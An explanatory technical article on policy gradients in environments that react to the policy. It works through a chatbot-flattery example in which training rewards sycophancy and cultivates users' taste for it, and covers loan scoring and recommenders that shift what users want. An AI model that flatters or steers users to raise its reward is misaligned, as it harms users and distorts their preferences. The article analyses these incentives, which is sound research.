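# Policy gradients when the environment is people or models that react to the policy

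## How policy gradients work and what they leave out when the environment reacts

Policy-gradient methods are a family of algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards instead of worked answers. The system acts and receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts it so that actions with above-average rewards become more probable. Developers use these methods to train game-playing programs, recommender systems and large language models. The mathematics, developed in the 1980s and 1990s, assumes that the rules by which the environment responds to actions stay the same while the system changes. That assumption is harmless for a board game but doubtful for a product with users.

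The policy is the rule by which the system chooses its actions, and θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters. For a chatbot built on a language model, an action is a reply, and the policy is the set of probabilities the model assigns to possible replies in a given conversation. The environment is everything else that affects the outcome: the user and whatever turns the user's behaviour into a score. An episode is one stretch of interaction whose rewards count towards the actions taken in it. Depending on how the developer sets up the training, it can be a single question and answer, a long conversation or a year of visits. This choice matters a lot because it determines which rewards count towards an action.

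Within an episode, the state $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, such as the text so far and the user's mood and beliefs. The policy picks an action $a_t$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Two functions describe the environment. The transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ give the chance of each next state, and the reward function $r(s_t, a_t)$ scores the action taken in that state.

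### Deriving the policy gradient

Training aims at a high expected reward,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P_\theta}[R(\tau)],$$

where the trajectory $\tau$ is the full record of states and actions in one episode and $R(\tau)$ is the sum of its rewards. The probability of a trajectory is a product. It multiplies the chance $\rho(s_0)$ of the starting state by the policy's and the environment's probabilities at every step:

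$$P_\theta(\tau) = \rho(s_0) \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The policy gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$ is the direction in which to change θ so that $J$ rises fastest. Computing it looks awkward, because θ changes which trajectories occur, and an average over trajectories is all that anyone can observe. OpenAI's *Part 3*, the policy-optimization chapter of its Spinning Up tutorial, goes through the standard way around this. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau)\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this turns the gradient of an average back into an average:

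$$\nabla J(\theta) = \int \nabla P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\big].$$

The logarithm also turns the product into a sum, with one term for the starting state, one for each action and one for each transition. At this point the environment disappears. If $\rho$, $P$ and the rewards do not depend on θ, their gradients are zero, and only the policy's own terms survive:

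$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R(\tau)\Big].$$

The policy gradient formula doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities, which lecture notes from Stanford's machine-learning course CS229 describe as lucky. Nobody knows these probabilities for a human user, but a developer can still estimate the gradient by running the policy, recording episodes and rewards, and averaging over the episodes.

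Two refinements make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. The first replaces $R(\tau)$ with $G_t$, the sum of rewards from step $t$ onwards, because an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The second subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward in that state. Both work because, for any probability distribution that depends on θ, the average of $\nabla \log P_\theta(x)$ is zero, since probabilities sum to one. The average is still zero after multiplying by anything that does not depend on $x$.

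Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, named updates of this form REINFORCE and proved that, with one common learning rate, the average update is proportional to the gradient of expected reward. This result assumes that expected reward depends only on the parameters, which is true only if the environment draws its inputs and rewards from distributions that do not change over time. Otherwise, expected reward also depends on time and on the history of the system. Williams writes that "we tacitly assume throughout" that no such change occurs.

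In 1999 Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved the version now known as the policy gradient theorem:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_s d^\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, Q^\pi(s,a).$$

Here $d^\pi(s)$ measures how often the policy visits state $s$, and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ there and following the policy afterwards. Changing the policy changes which states it visits, but the gradient needs no term for the change in $d^\pi$ because $Q^\pi$ already includes the value of every later state that an action leads to. The proof differentiates the value of one state, which gives an expression containing the same derivative for the next state, and expands this repeatedly to the end of the episode. It requires only that $P$ and $r$ do not change when θ changes.

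### The response term

In *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) proposed a framework in which each policy produces its own environment, with transition probabilities $P_\theta$ and rewards $r_\theta$. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) describe ordinary reinforcement learning as the special case in which these two functions do not depend on the policy.

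The derivation runs as before until the step at which the environment's terms vanished. Now they remain:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, G_t\Big]}_{\text{standard gradient}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)\, G_{t+1} + \sum_t \nabla r_\theta(s_t, a_t)\Big]}_{\text{response term}}$$

The term with $\nabla \log P_\theta$ is positive when a policy change makes people more likely to move into states that lead to high rewards. The term with $\nabla r_\theta$ is positive when the same behaviour in the same state earns more than it did before the change. If the policy's reputation also changes who turns up, the gradient gains a similar third term, $\nabla \log \rho_\theta(s_0)\, R(\tau)$. The formal models usually hold the starting distribution fixed, although Mandal and colleagues mention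 recommender systems whose mix of users shifts.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Performative Policy Gradient* and build a training algorithm on it, but their printed theorem needs a correction. The theorem multiplies $\nabla \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ by the advantage of the action $a_t$, which is how much better that action is than the policy's average. The advantage does not depend on which next state $s_{t+1}$ occurs, so by the lemma above the whole transition part would average to zero, and the formula would miss every reaction that works through people's later states. The line just before this formula in their proof correctly uses the full return instead of the advantage. Dropping the rewards that precede $s_{t+1}$ from that return gives the form shown here.

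$J(\theta, \varphi)$ denotes the reward of policy θ in the environment that policy φ has brought about. The standard gradient differentiates with respect to the first argument only, and the response term is the derivative with respect to the second. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) uses the same split for supervised learning in which the data shift in response to a model's predictions.

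### Reactions within an episode and across updates

A user who approves of flattery doesn't violate the assumptions behind the standard policy gradient. Suppose a user gives a thumbs-up to 90% of flattering replies and 60% of candid ones, regardless of how the chatbot generally behaves. The reward function is then fixed, so the standard gradient is exactly correct, and it points towards more flattery.

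The same holds for slower effects inside a conversation. A compliment in the first turn may make the user less critical in the fifth and so raise the final rating. That rating is part of $G_t$ for the first turn, so training makes the compliment more probable. The environment is still fixed in the mathematical sense, even if the system changes the user's mind a great deal, because the rule that determines the next state from the current state and reply stays the same. When such changes increase reward, the standard gradient includes the full incentive to cause them.

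The derivation fails only when responses shift because the policy as a whole has shifted. People who hear that a chatbot praises everything start to discount its praise, and a person who meets flattery everywhere may come to expect it. In these cases the reward for one reply depends on how the system behaves in all its other conversations, and no single episode contains that dependence. This can happen even when nobody is trying to manipulate the system. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route out of a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that they congest the road, and the prediction becomes false.

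Whether the standard gradient accounts for a reaction depends partly on how an episode is defined, even when the reaction itself is the same. For example, a user's taste for praise may grow over months of use. If an episode is one conversation, each conversation starts with whatever taste the user developed with earlier versions of the chatbot, and the standard gradient omits the growth. If an episode covers all of that user's conversations, the growth happens within it, and the standard gradient reinforces replies that encourage it.

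People's reactions usually reach a language model indirectly, through a reward model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of model outputs and say which they prefer. Developers then use these judgements to train the reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a score, so that preferred replies score higher. The language model is the policy, and a policy-gradient method trains it to produce higher-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. While the reward model is frozen, the environment is fixed. If the raters liked flattery, flattering replies will score higher, and the gradient will push the policy towards them. The environment reacts across updates when developers collect fresh judgements on the new policy's outputs and retrain the reward model, because the reward then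 depends on the policy that produced those outputs. In that setting, the missing part of the gradient is called the steering term.

### A worked example: flattery

A chatbot with two kinds of reply is enough to show what the response term does. Let $p$ be the share of flattering replies, with candid replies making up the rest. A candid reply always earns 0.6. The policy has a single parameter, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is the two-action logistic unit that Williams analysed. For this unit $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ equals $1-p$ after a flattering reply and $-p$ after a candid one. The average standard update is therefore proportional to

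$$p(1-p)\,\big(r_{\text{flattery}} - r_{\text{candid}}\big).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ affects only the speed. The direction depends on which kind of reply earns more at the moment.

In case A, users discount common praise, and a flattering reply earns $0.9 - 0.6p$. When flattery is rare it beats candour by 0.3, so the standard update raises $p$. It keeps doing so until the two kinds of reply earn the same, at $p = 0.5$, where the average reward is 0.60. That is exactly what a chatbot with no flattery at all would have earned. Now count the reaction. The average reward is

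$$J = p(0.9 - 0.6p) + (1-p)(0.6) = 0.6 + 0.3p - 0.6p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 0.25$, with a value of 0.6375.

The overshoot is easiest to explain at an intermediate value of $p$. At $p = 0.4$, a flattering reply earns 0.66, which is 0.06 more than a non-flattering one in the logs. Replacing one reply in a hundred with flattery gains 0.0006 per reply on average. But it also lowers the reward of every flattering reply by 0.006, and because 40% of replies are flattering, the average loss is 0.0024. The standard gradient has no term for this loss, which falls on replies that were already flattering. This is like a producer ignoring the effect of extra output on the price.

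In case B, users acquire a taste for flattery, and a flattering reply earns $0.5 + 0.4p$. This is less than a candid reply earns when $p$ is below 0.25, so the standard update lowers $p$ in that range and raises it when $p$ is above 0.25. The average reward is now $0.6 - 0.1p + 0.4p^2$, which increases with $p$ once $p$ exceeds 0.125. The two gradients therefore point in opposite directions between 0.125 and 0.25. In that range, following the standard gradient leads back to candour and an average reward of 0.6, while following the full gradient leads to a chatbot that only flatters, for users who have learned to like it, and an average reward of 0.9.

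| Case | Share flattering, $p$ | A flattering reply earns | Average reward | Standard gradient | Response term | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.624 | +0.24 | −0.06 | +0.18 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.6375 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.594 | −0.06 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.596 | −0.02 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
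| B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.10 |

(The gradients are slopes with respect to $p$.)

The response term restrains flattery in A and promotes it in B. The term is negative if more flattery makes users value it less, and positive if more flattery makes them value it more. Adding the term to a training method therefore does not by itself protect against manipulation. In B, it adds an incentive to cultivate a taste for flattery, and the result counts as pure gain in $J$, which measures users' approval but not whether they are better off with their new taste.

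Leaving the term out is not a safeguard either. If training in case B starts at $p = 0.3$, the standard gradient already points towards flattery. Each update makes flattery more common, so users come to like it more, and its lead grows in the next batch of data. Users' taste shifts completely towards flattery, although no part of the gradient rewards shifting it.

### Stable and optimal policies

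The resting points in the example have standard names. A performatively stable policy is a best policy for the environment it produces, meaning that $\theta_S$ maximises $J(\theta, \theta_S)$ over θ. Retraining on current data gives no reason to change it. A performatively optimal policy has the highest reward after the environment reacts to it, so it maximises $J(\theta, \theta)$. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) introduced both ideas for supervised learning. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologize" that perform the act they name.

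In case A the stable policy is $p = 0.5$ and the optimal one is $p = 0.25$. The optimal policy is not stable because, in the environment it creates, flattery earns 0.75 and candour earns 0.6, so the next standard update moves the policy away from it. In case B the all-candid and all-flattering policies are both stable, but only the all-flattering one is optimal. The point $p = 0.25$, where both replies earn the same, is also stable, but any small change in $p$ from there grows.

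Other examples show the same kind of gap as case A, so it is not an artifact of the numbers chosen there. Izzo and colleagues study a problem of the same form, where the loss is linear in the parameter and the mean of the data shifts linearly with it, and find that gradient steps settle at exactly twice the optimal parameter value. Mandal and colleagues give a similar example with one state and two actions. When the policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, action $a$ earns $\tfrac12 - \epsilon\theta$ and action $b$ earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon\theta$. Always playing $b$ is stable and earns $\tfrac12$ per step, but playing $a$ a quarter of the time raises the reward of $b$ and earns $\tfrac12 + \epsilon/8$. How much this matters in practice depends on how strongly people react. *Performative Prediction* and the work after it show that stable and optimal points lie close together when the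 loss is well behaved and the data shift only gently. Outside those conditions, the distance can be large.

Developers might aim for stability partly because ordinary retraining finds it and partly because it is easy to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one can confirm a model is stable by looking only at that model and its own data, but confirming that it is optimal means comparing it with every other model, each in the environment it would create. Retraining can still fail to reach stability. If the developer in case A fully re-optimises after each deployment instead of taking small steps, the policy jumps to all flattery, which then earns only 0.3, so it jumps to all candour, which makes flattery worth 0.9 again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

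In longer interactions, the standard gradient may also converge to a policy that is stable only in a weaker sense. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes a local test of stability from a global one. The local test weights each state by how often the current policy visits it, and a policy passes exactly when the standard gradient offers no improvement. The global test weights states by how often a rival policy would visit them. Mandal constructs a chain of states in which a policy passes the local test although a better policy exists, even with the environment held fixed. According to the paper, a suitable algorithm reaches local stability with a mixture of policies, however abruptly the environment reacts, but global stability requires a limit on how far the transition probabilities can move.

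The full gradient can get stuck at a local peak. In case B, starting from $p = 0.1$, it leads to all candour, a local peak at 0.6, and never reaches the 0.9 on the other side of the dip. Chen and Huang prove that every resting point of the full gradient is optimal if the objective includes a bonus for randomness (an entropy regulariser) that is strong enough relative to the environment's sensitivity. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.2 in case B, the full gradient has a single resting point, at about 97% flattery, and reaches it from any start. The standard gradient with the same bonus settles at about 72%. The bonus that keeps the full gradient from getting stuck therefore also ensures that training finds the acquired taste for flattery.

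One deployment doesn't provide enough information to estimate the response term. Logs collected at $p = 0.4$ show what flattery earns at $p = 0.4$, but not how that figure would change at 0.5. Izzo and colleagues estimate the slope from differences between successive past deployments, and Chen and Huang try slightly different policies and compare their rewards. Companies do something similar with A/B tests, in which they give two versions of a product to separate groups of users and keep the one that scores better. Such a test is an outer loop around the gradient step and can bring the response term back in. In case B, a group at $p = 0.3$ will average 0.606 and a group at $p = 0.2$ only 0.596, so the test selects the version with more flattery, even though the gradient within the $p = 0.2$ version pushes towards less.

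This works only if each group reacts to its own version and has had time to adapt. In *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) drop the assumption that people adapt at once and let the data also depend on the population's previous state. When people adapt slowly, a short test can favor the worse version. Suppose that in case A a company is at the optimum, $p = 0.25$, and tests $p = 0.5$ for a week, but users need months to become jaded. During the test flattery still earns 0.75, so the new version averages 0.675 and the old one 0.6375. The company adopts the new version, and its average falls to 0.60 once users have adjusted.

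## Loan approval: a policy that changes the people it judges

A bank's loan decisions affect the finances of people it will score later. Basu and colleagues open their paper with this example. In round $t$, each applicant's credit score $x$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu_t$. The bank sets a threshold $\theta$ and approves an applicant with probability $1/(1+e^{-k(x-\theta)})$, which is close to 1 well above the threshold and close to 0 well below it. The bank earns $R$ if a borrower repays and loses $L$ if the borrower defaults, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. $U(\theta,\mu)$ is the bank's expected profit per applicant when the mean score is $\mu$.

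Approvals then move the mean. If $g(\theta,\mu)$ is the share of applicants the bank approves, the mean follows

$$\mu_{t+1} = (1-\kappa)\,\mu_t + \kappa\, f\big(g(\theta,\mu_t)\big).$$

The function $f$ converts the approval rate into the level towards which scores drift, and $\kappa$ lies between 0 and 1. Basu and colleagues call $\kappa$ the performative strength, but it only sets how fast scores drift. Once the mean score settles at $\mu^*$, $\kappa$ cancels out of the equation and leaves $\mu^*(\theta) = f(g(\theta,\mu^*(\theta)))$. How far the population eventually moves therefore depends on $f$.

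A bank that ignores applicants' reaction to its policy picks the threshold that maximises $U(\theta,\mu_0)$, where $\mu_0$ is today's mean, while a bank that accounts for it maximises $U(\theta,\mu^*(\theta))$. In a simulation with $\kappa = 0.5$, the first threshold earned less than the second, averaged over 20 runs. This gap appears only as a plot for one invented population, so it doesn't indicate what a real bank would lose.

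The direction of the correction is easy to work out. The slope of long-run profit is

$$\frac{dU}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial U}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial U}{\partial \mu}\,\frac{d\mu^*}{d\theta},$$

where the last product is the response term. Suppose that loans help people build up capital, so that $f$ rises with the approval rate. A higher threshold then lowers the mean score, and a lower mean normally means lower profit, so the response term is negative and favours a more lenient threshold. The bank should make some loans that lose money today because they improve the pool of later applicants. If easy credit damages scores instead, the term favours a stricter threshold.

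### When retraining settles

A bank that doesn't know $f$ will usually retrain its model on recent data. The main question of performative prediction, the study of predictive models that change the data they predict, is whether this retraining converges. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two ways a lender's model can change its data. First, a customer with a high predicted risk gets a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank might handle this by predicting risk separately for each rate. Second, customers learn what the model rewards and change their payment patterns to suit it. This is harder to handle because the correlations in the old data stop holding.

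*Performative Prediction* gives a condition under which retraining converges. Let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data that appears after the bank deploys a model with parameters $\theta$, and let the loss be the penalty for prediction errors, which training minimises. The condition uses three numbers:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly the data react. Changing the parameters by a distance $d$ changes the data distribution by at most $\varepsilon d$, measured by the earth mover's distance (the least average distance that probability mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other).
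- The strong convexity $\gamma$ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value.
- The smoothness $\beta$ limits how much the gradient of the loss changes per unit of change in the data or the parameters.

Retraining converges to a single stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. Suppose two deployed models have parameters a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the gradients used in the next round of training differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. Since the loss has curvature of at least $\gamma$, the two retrained models are at most $\varepsilon(\beta/\gamma)d$ apart. When $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below one, each round shrinks the distance between any two models, so retraining converges to the same point from any starting point.

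The paper also shows that each assumption is needed. If the loss is linear in the parameter, so that $\gamma = 0$, retraining can jump between $-1$ and $1$ forever, however small the sensitivity $\varepsilon$. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that the limit on $\varepsilon$ loosens to $\varepsilon < \gamma/((1-\alpha)\beta)$ if at least a share $\alpha$ of the data is unaffected by the model in every round. A bank could then tolerate twice the sensitivity if half of its data in each round came from people its model had not influenced.

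The biased-coin example in *Performative Prediction* can serve as a simple model of lending. Applicants have either a strong credit file ($X=1$) or a weak one ($X=-1$). The bank predicts repayment with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta X$ and trains to minimise squared error. The true probability is $\tfrac12 + mX + \varepsilon\theta X$, so predictions are partly self-fulfilling, as they would be if a low score led to a high interest rate. If $m = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and the bank starts by giving everyone the same score, 60% of applicants with strong files repay and 40% of those with weak files do. Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.1, then 0.13, then 0.139, and it converges to $m/(1-\varepsilon) \approx 0.143$. The predicted repayment rates are then 64% and 36%, which match the actual rates.

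A stable point need not be a good one, even when retraining converges to it. *Performative Prediction* bounds the distance between stable and optimal parameters by $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L$ is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. This bound is useful only if $L$ is small. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which retraining converges to the only stable point when $\varepsilon$ is between $\gamma/2\beta$ and $\gamma/\beta$, but that point has the highest loss of any parameter choice once the reaction to the model is counted.

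### Stability in reinforcement learning

A lender that follows customers over several years has a harder problem than one that makes a single prediction, because its policy affects which financial situations they reach later. Mandal and colleagues extend the retraining result to this setting. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often it takes each action in each state, and subtract a penalty of weight $\lambda$ on the squared size of this measure. The penalty provides the curvature that $\gamma$ provided before. When transition probabilities change, the set of achievable occupancy measures changes too, so the old proof no longer applies directly. Mandal and colleagues therefore work with an equivalent dual form of the optimisation problem.

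The resulting guarantee is very demanding. With $S$ states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transitions, the theorem requires

$$\lambda > \frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r + 5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-0.9)^4}.$$

For a grid of 64 squares, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and transitions that don't react, this penalty comes to about 1.2 million, which would far outweigh the rewards. Basu and colleagues ran the method on such a grid with $\lambda = 0.1$, and it still settled almost perfectly. So the theorem doesn't explain why retraining works in the cases where people have tried it.

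Populations also take time to adjust. In the lending equation with $\kappa = 0.1$ and a steady approval rate, the mean score covers a tenth of the distance to its new level in one round and about 65% in ten. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, model this by letting each round's environment depend on the previous environment as well as on the current policy. They compare retraining every round with keeping a policy in place for several rounds before retraining. They also propose a mixed method that waits several rounds, then trains on data from all of them, with more weight on recent rounds. In their simulations the mixed method converges fastest. It also needs less data per round. With three rounds, each weighted 1.1 times as heavily as the one before, the number of samples per round required under their bound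 is about 37% of the number for plain waiting.

Several lenders may be changing the same population at once. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that each follow their own policy gradient. It assumes a potential game, in which a single shared function tracks what any player gains by changing its policy. The learners reach an approximately stable equilibrium, with an extra error that grows with how strongly the environment reacts to their policies.

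All these methods aim at stability, and some learners can do no better, according to *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021). In a Newcomblike environment, rewards or transitions depend directly on the policy. The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which someone predicts a person's choice and fills a box with money or leaves it empty based on that prediction. The result applies to value-based learners, which estimate how much each action earns and favour the best. As *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises it, these learners can converge only to ratifiable policies and may fail to reach the optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if the actions it takes still look best given that the agent follows it, which is close to performative stability.

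In the one-state example by Mandal and colleagues, this kind of learner drifts away from the optimal mixture towards action $b$, which earns more while the mixture is in use. To keep the mixture, the learner would have to compare whole policies instead of single actions.

### Training for the optimum

Chen and Huang compare whole policies in this way. At each step, their algorithm picks random directions, tests the current policy shifted slightly each way along them, and uses the differences in total reward to estimate the full gradient. It doesn't need a model of how people react, because each shifted policy is tested in the environment that policy produces. They prove that with a strong enough entropy bonus, the algorithm gets as close as desired to an optimal policy. It also outperforms repeated retraining in their simulation.

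The number of policy evaluations needed grows roughly as the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. This is practical in a simulator, but a bank would have to apply each trial policy to real applicants and wait for it to affect their finances before it could compare the policies meaningfully.

Basu and colleagues avoid these trials by computing the response term from a model of the environment. Their algorithm, Performative Policy Gradient (PePG), repeats the following steps:

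1. Run the current policy and record states, actions and rewards.
2. Add up the rewards that follow each action.
3. Subtract a fitted prediction of the reward expected from that state, which gives an estimate of the action's advantage.
4. Multiply this estimate by the gradient of the log-probability of the action plus that of the next state, and add the gradient of the reward function.
5. Move the policy parameters in the resulting direction and refit the predictions.

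The error in their printed theorem does not affect this procedure, because the observed rewards, unlike the exact advantage, depend on the next state.

Step 4 requires formulas for how transition probabilities and rewards change with the policy's parameters. For the lender, this means knowing $f$ and its slope, which the bank doesn't know. The paper's detailed convergence analysis assumes that the reward for an action is proportional to the policy's parameter for that action, up to a cap. Raising the parameter then makes the action more common and also increases its reward. This describes a self-reinforcing environment, like the one in which users acquire a taste for flattery. If borrowers become overextended, approving loans more often would instead lower the reward for approval.

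The convergence guarantee is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. It assumes bounded rewards and an environment that changes smoothly with the policy, and even then it allows a leftover error that further training does not remove. In the special case above, this error is of order $R_{\max}/(1-\text{discount})$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between $-1$ and $1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, every policy has a value between $-10$ and $10$ and the error is around 10, so the bound gives almost no information about how close the final policy is to the best one. Basu and colleagues point out that bounds for stability-seeking methods are looser still, but comparing two upper limits doesn't show which method performs better. They also note that in their general analysis the error vanishes if the environment's reaction dies away over time.

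The evidence that PePG works therefore comes mostly from an experiment in an 8-by-8 grid world, where one agent proposes moves towards a goal and a second agent can override them. The second agent's behaviour depends on the first agent's policy, so it represents the reacting population. After 1,000 iterations, averaged over 20 runs, PePG reached a value of about 18, and a version with an entropy bonus reached about 11. The retraining method of Mandal and colleagues stayed near 0, and the mixed method of Rank and colleagues made no notable progress either.

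These values are hard to interpret. The paper's appendix lists a penalty of 0.01 for an ordinary square, 0.02 for the goal, 0.5 for a hazard and 0.05 for an override, with no positive rewards, so no policy could earn a total above zero, let alone 18. The plotted value must include something else, and the paper doesn't explain what. If it includes the assumed reward that rises with the policy's parameters, for example, training could increase the value just by enlarging those parameters.

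Even at face value, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the response term. The competing methods aim for stability and optimise a different, penalised objective. The experiment doesn't include an ordinary policy gradient, which would differ from PePG only in lacking the response term, or Chen and Huang's trial-based method. Basu and colleagues say that the grid world is the only benchmark available for performative reinforcement learning. Nobody has yet shown in this line of work that a lender, or any other business with real customers, would do better with such an algorithm.

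### Serving applicants or steering them

In the miniature loan book, the parameter with the lowest squared error after borrowers react is $m/(1-2\varepsilon) = 0.25$, well above the stable value of 0.143. If the algorithm found this optimum, the bank would predict repayment rates of 75% for strong files and 25% for weak ones. The actual rates would be 67.5% and 32.5%, so the predictions would be too extreme for both groups. They still minimize squared error because exaggerated scores push the two groups' repayment rates further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. This harms people with weak files, whose repayment rate falls from 36% at the stable value to 32.5% at the optimum.

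Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, give a way to separate the two sources of improvement. Let $R(\varphi,\theta)$ be the loss of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\varphi$ produced. Then the loss after people react is

$$R(\theta,\theta) = \underbrace{R(\varphi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}} + \underbrace{R(\theta,\theta) - R(\varphi,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

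On the data that the stable model produced, switching to the exaggerated scores raises the squared error from 0.230 to 0.241, so they describe existing borrowers less accurately. The error falls to 0.225 only after borrowers react to the new scores, which means the whole gain comes from changing the borrowers.

How much a firm can gain like this depends on its performative power, which Hardt and colleagues define as

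$$\sup_{c}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u \in \mathcal U} \mathbb{E}\big[\text{dist}(z(u), z_c(u))\big].$$

Here $z(u)$ is person $u$'s current data, $z_c(u)$ is what that data would be if the firm made change $c$, and the formula takes the change with the largest average effect. Hardt and colleagues prove that this quantity limits how much a firm can gain by optimising for the population's reaction instead of learning from existing data. A firm with little power can do hardly any better than ordinary learning. A powerful firm can profit by changing people's behaviour so that they are easier to predict or sell to, and the paper mentions a video platform that recommends addictive content to raise engagement.

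In their model, a monopoly has the most power, particularly if it can tailor decisions to individuals, and two firms that offer perfect substitutes can have none. For the loan book, this suggests that the danger is greatest when borrowers have no other lender. If people with weak files can borrow from a rival at a fair rate, the bank's score has little effect on whether they repay, so the sensitivity approaches zero and the stable and optimal scores coincide.

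The measure doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. A lender that approves more people because loans build their capital also exercises performative power, and both sides may benefit. This lender differs from the one with exaggerated scores because its objective rewards something that borrowers also want.

### Estimating how strongly people react

Both the harmless and the harmful uses require an estimate of the reaction, and research in 2026 has made one easier to obtain. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies outcomes whose average is a signal $s$ that does not depend on the model, plus $b$ times the deployed prediction. For a video platform, $s$ might reflect the quality of a video, and $b$ the extra watch time that comes from displaying it prominently because the model predicted a long watch time. With squared error and a penalty of weight $\delta$ on large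 predictions, retraining follows

$$h_{t+1} = \frac{s + b\,h_t}{1+\delta}.$$

This converges whenever $|b| < 1+\delta$, so a large enough penalty ensures convergence however strong the feedback is. The predictions end up proportional to $s$, which preserves the ranking of the videos but puts them on the wrong scale. With $b = 1.5$ and $\delta = 3$, they settle at $0.4s$. The stable point without the penalty is $-2s$, which would rank the worst videos first, so converging to the penalised answer is arguably better than stability in the original sense.

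The bank can use the same equation to calculate $b$ after only two rounds of retraining, because each change in the predictions is $b/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change. This works only if the signal and the feedback stay constant during those rounds. If a recession began between two retrainings, the bank would mistake part of the recession's effect for a reaction to the model.

With limited data, errors in the estimates also carry over from one round to the next, because a mistaken model produces the data for its successor. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) derive confidence regions that account for these errors. They estimate how the log-probability of the data changes with the deployed parameters, which is the supervised-learning counterpart of the transition gradient in the response term. They deploy slightly perturbed versions of the model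 and fit this gradient directly, without modelling the whole population. In their experiments, which include simulated school interventions and a system that routes questions among language models, conventional confidence regions contained the stable point much less often than they should.

In the miniature loan book, Hardt's two-step calculation uses the parameter's moves from 0 to 0.1 and then to 0.13. The second change is 0.3 times the first, so $b = 0.3$ and the signal is 0.1. From $b$ and the signal, the bank can calculate both the accurate scores of 64% and 36% and the exaggerated scores of 75% and 25% without further retraining.

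## Recommender systems that change what users want

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or products to show each user, and developers often judge it by how well it predicts what users will click. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a recommender can do better on this measure either by predicting its users better or by changing them, for example by shifting their tastes, so that they become easier to predict. The bank with exaggerated credit scores gained in the second way.

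Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. In a recommender, the shift can change who uses the service, for example if moderate readers leave because they find the articles too inflammatory. It can also change what the remaining users like. Some shifts are welcome, as when a system that predicts collisions warns drivers so that the collisions don't happen. The worrying shifts are those that raise the algorithm's score in a way the developer didn't intend.

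Whether a learner exploits such a shift depends on both the score and the training method. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if the shift would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with unlimited training would act on it, and hidden if the learner would not. One way to hide the incentive is to make the learner myopic, so that it counts only the current step's reward. A myopic recommender may still change people's tastes by accident, but its training doesn't favour recommendations for having that effect.

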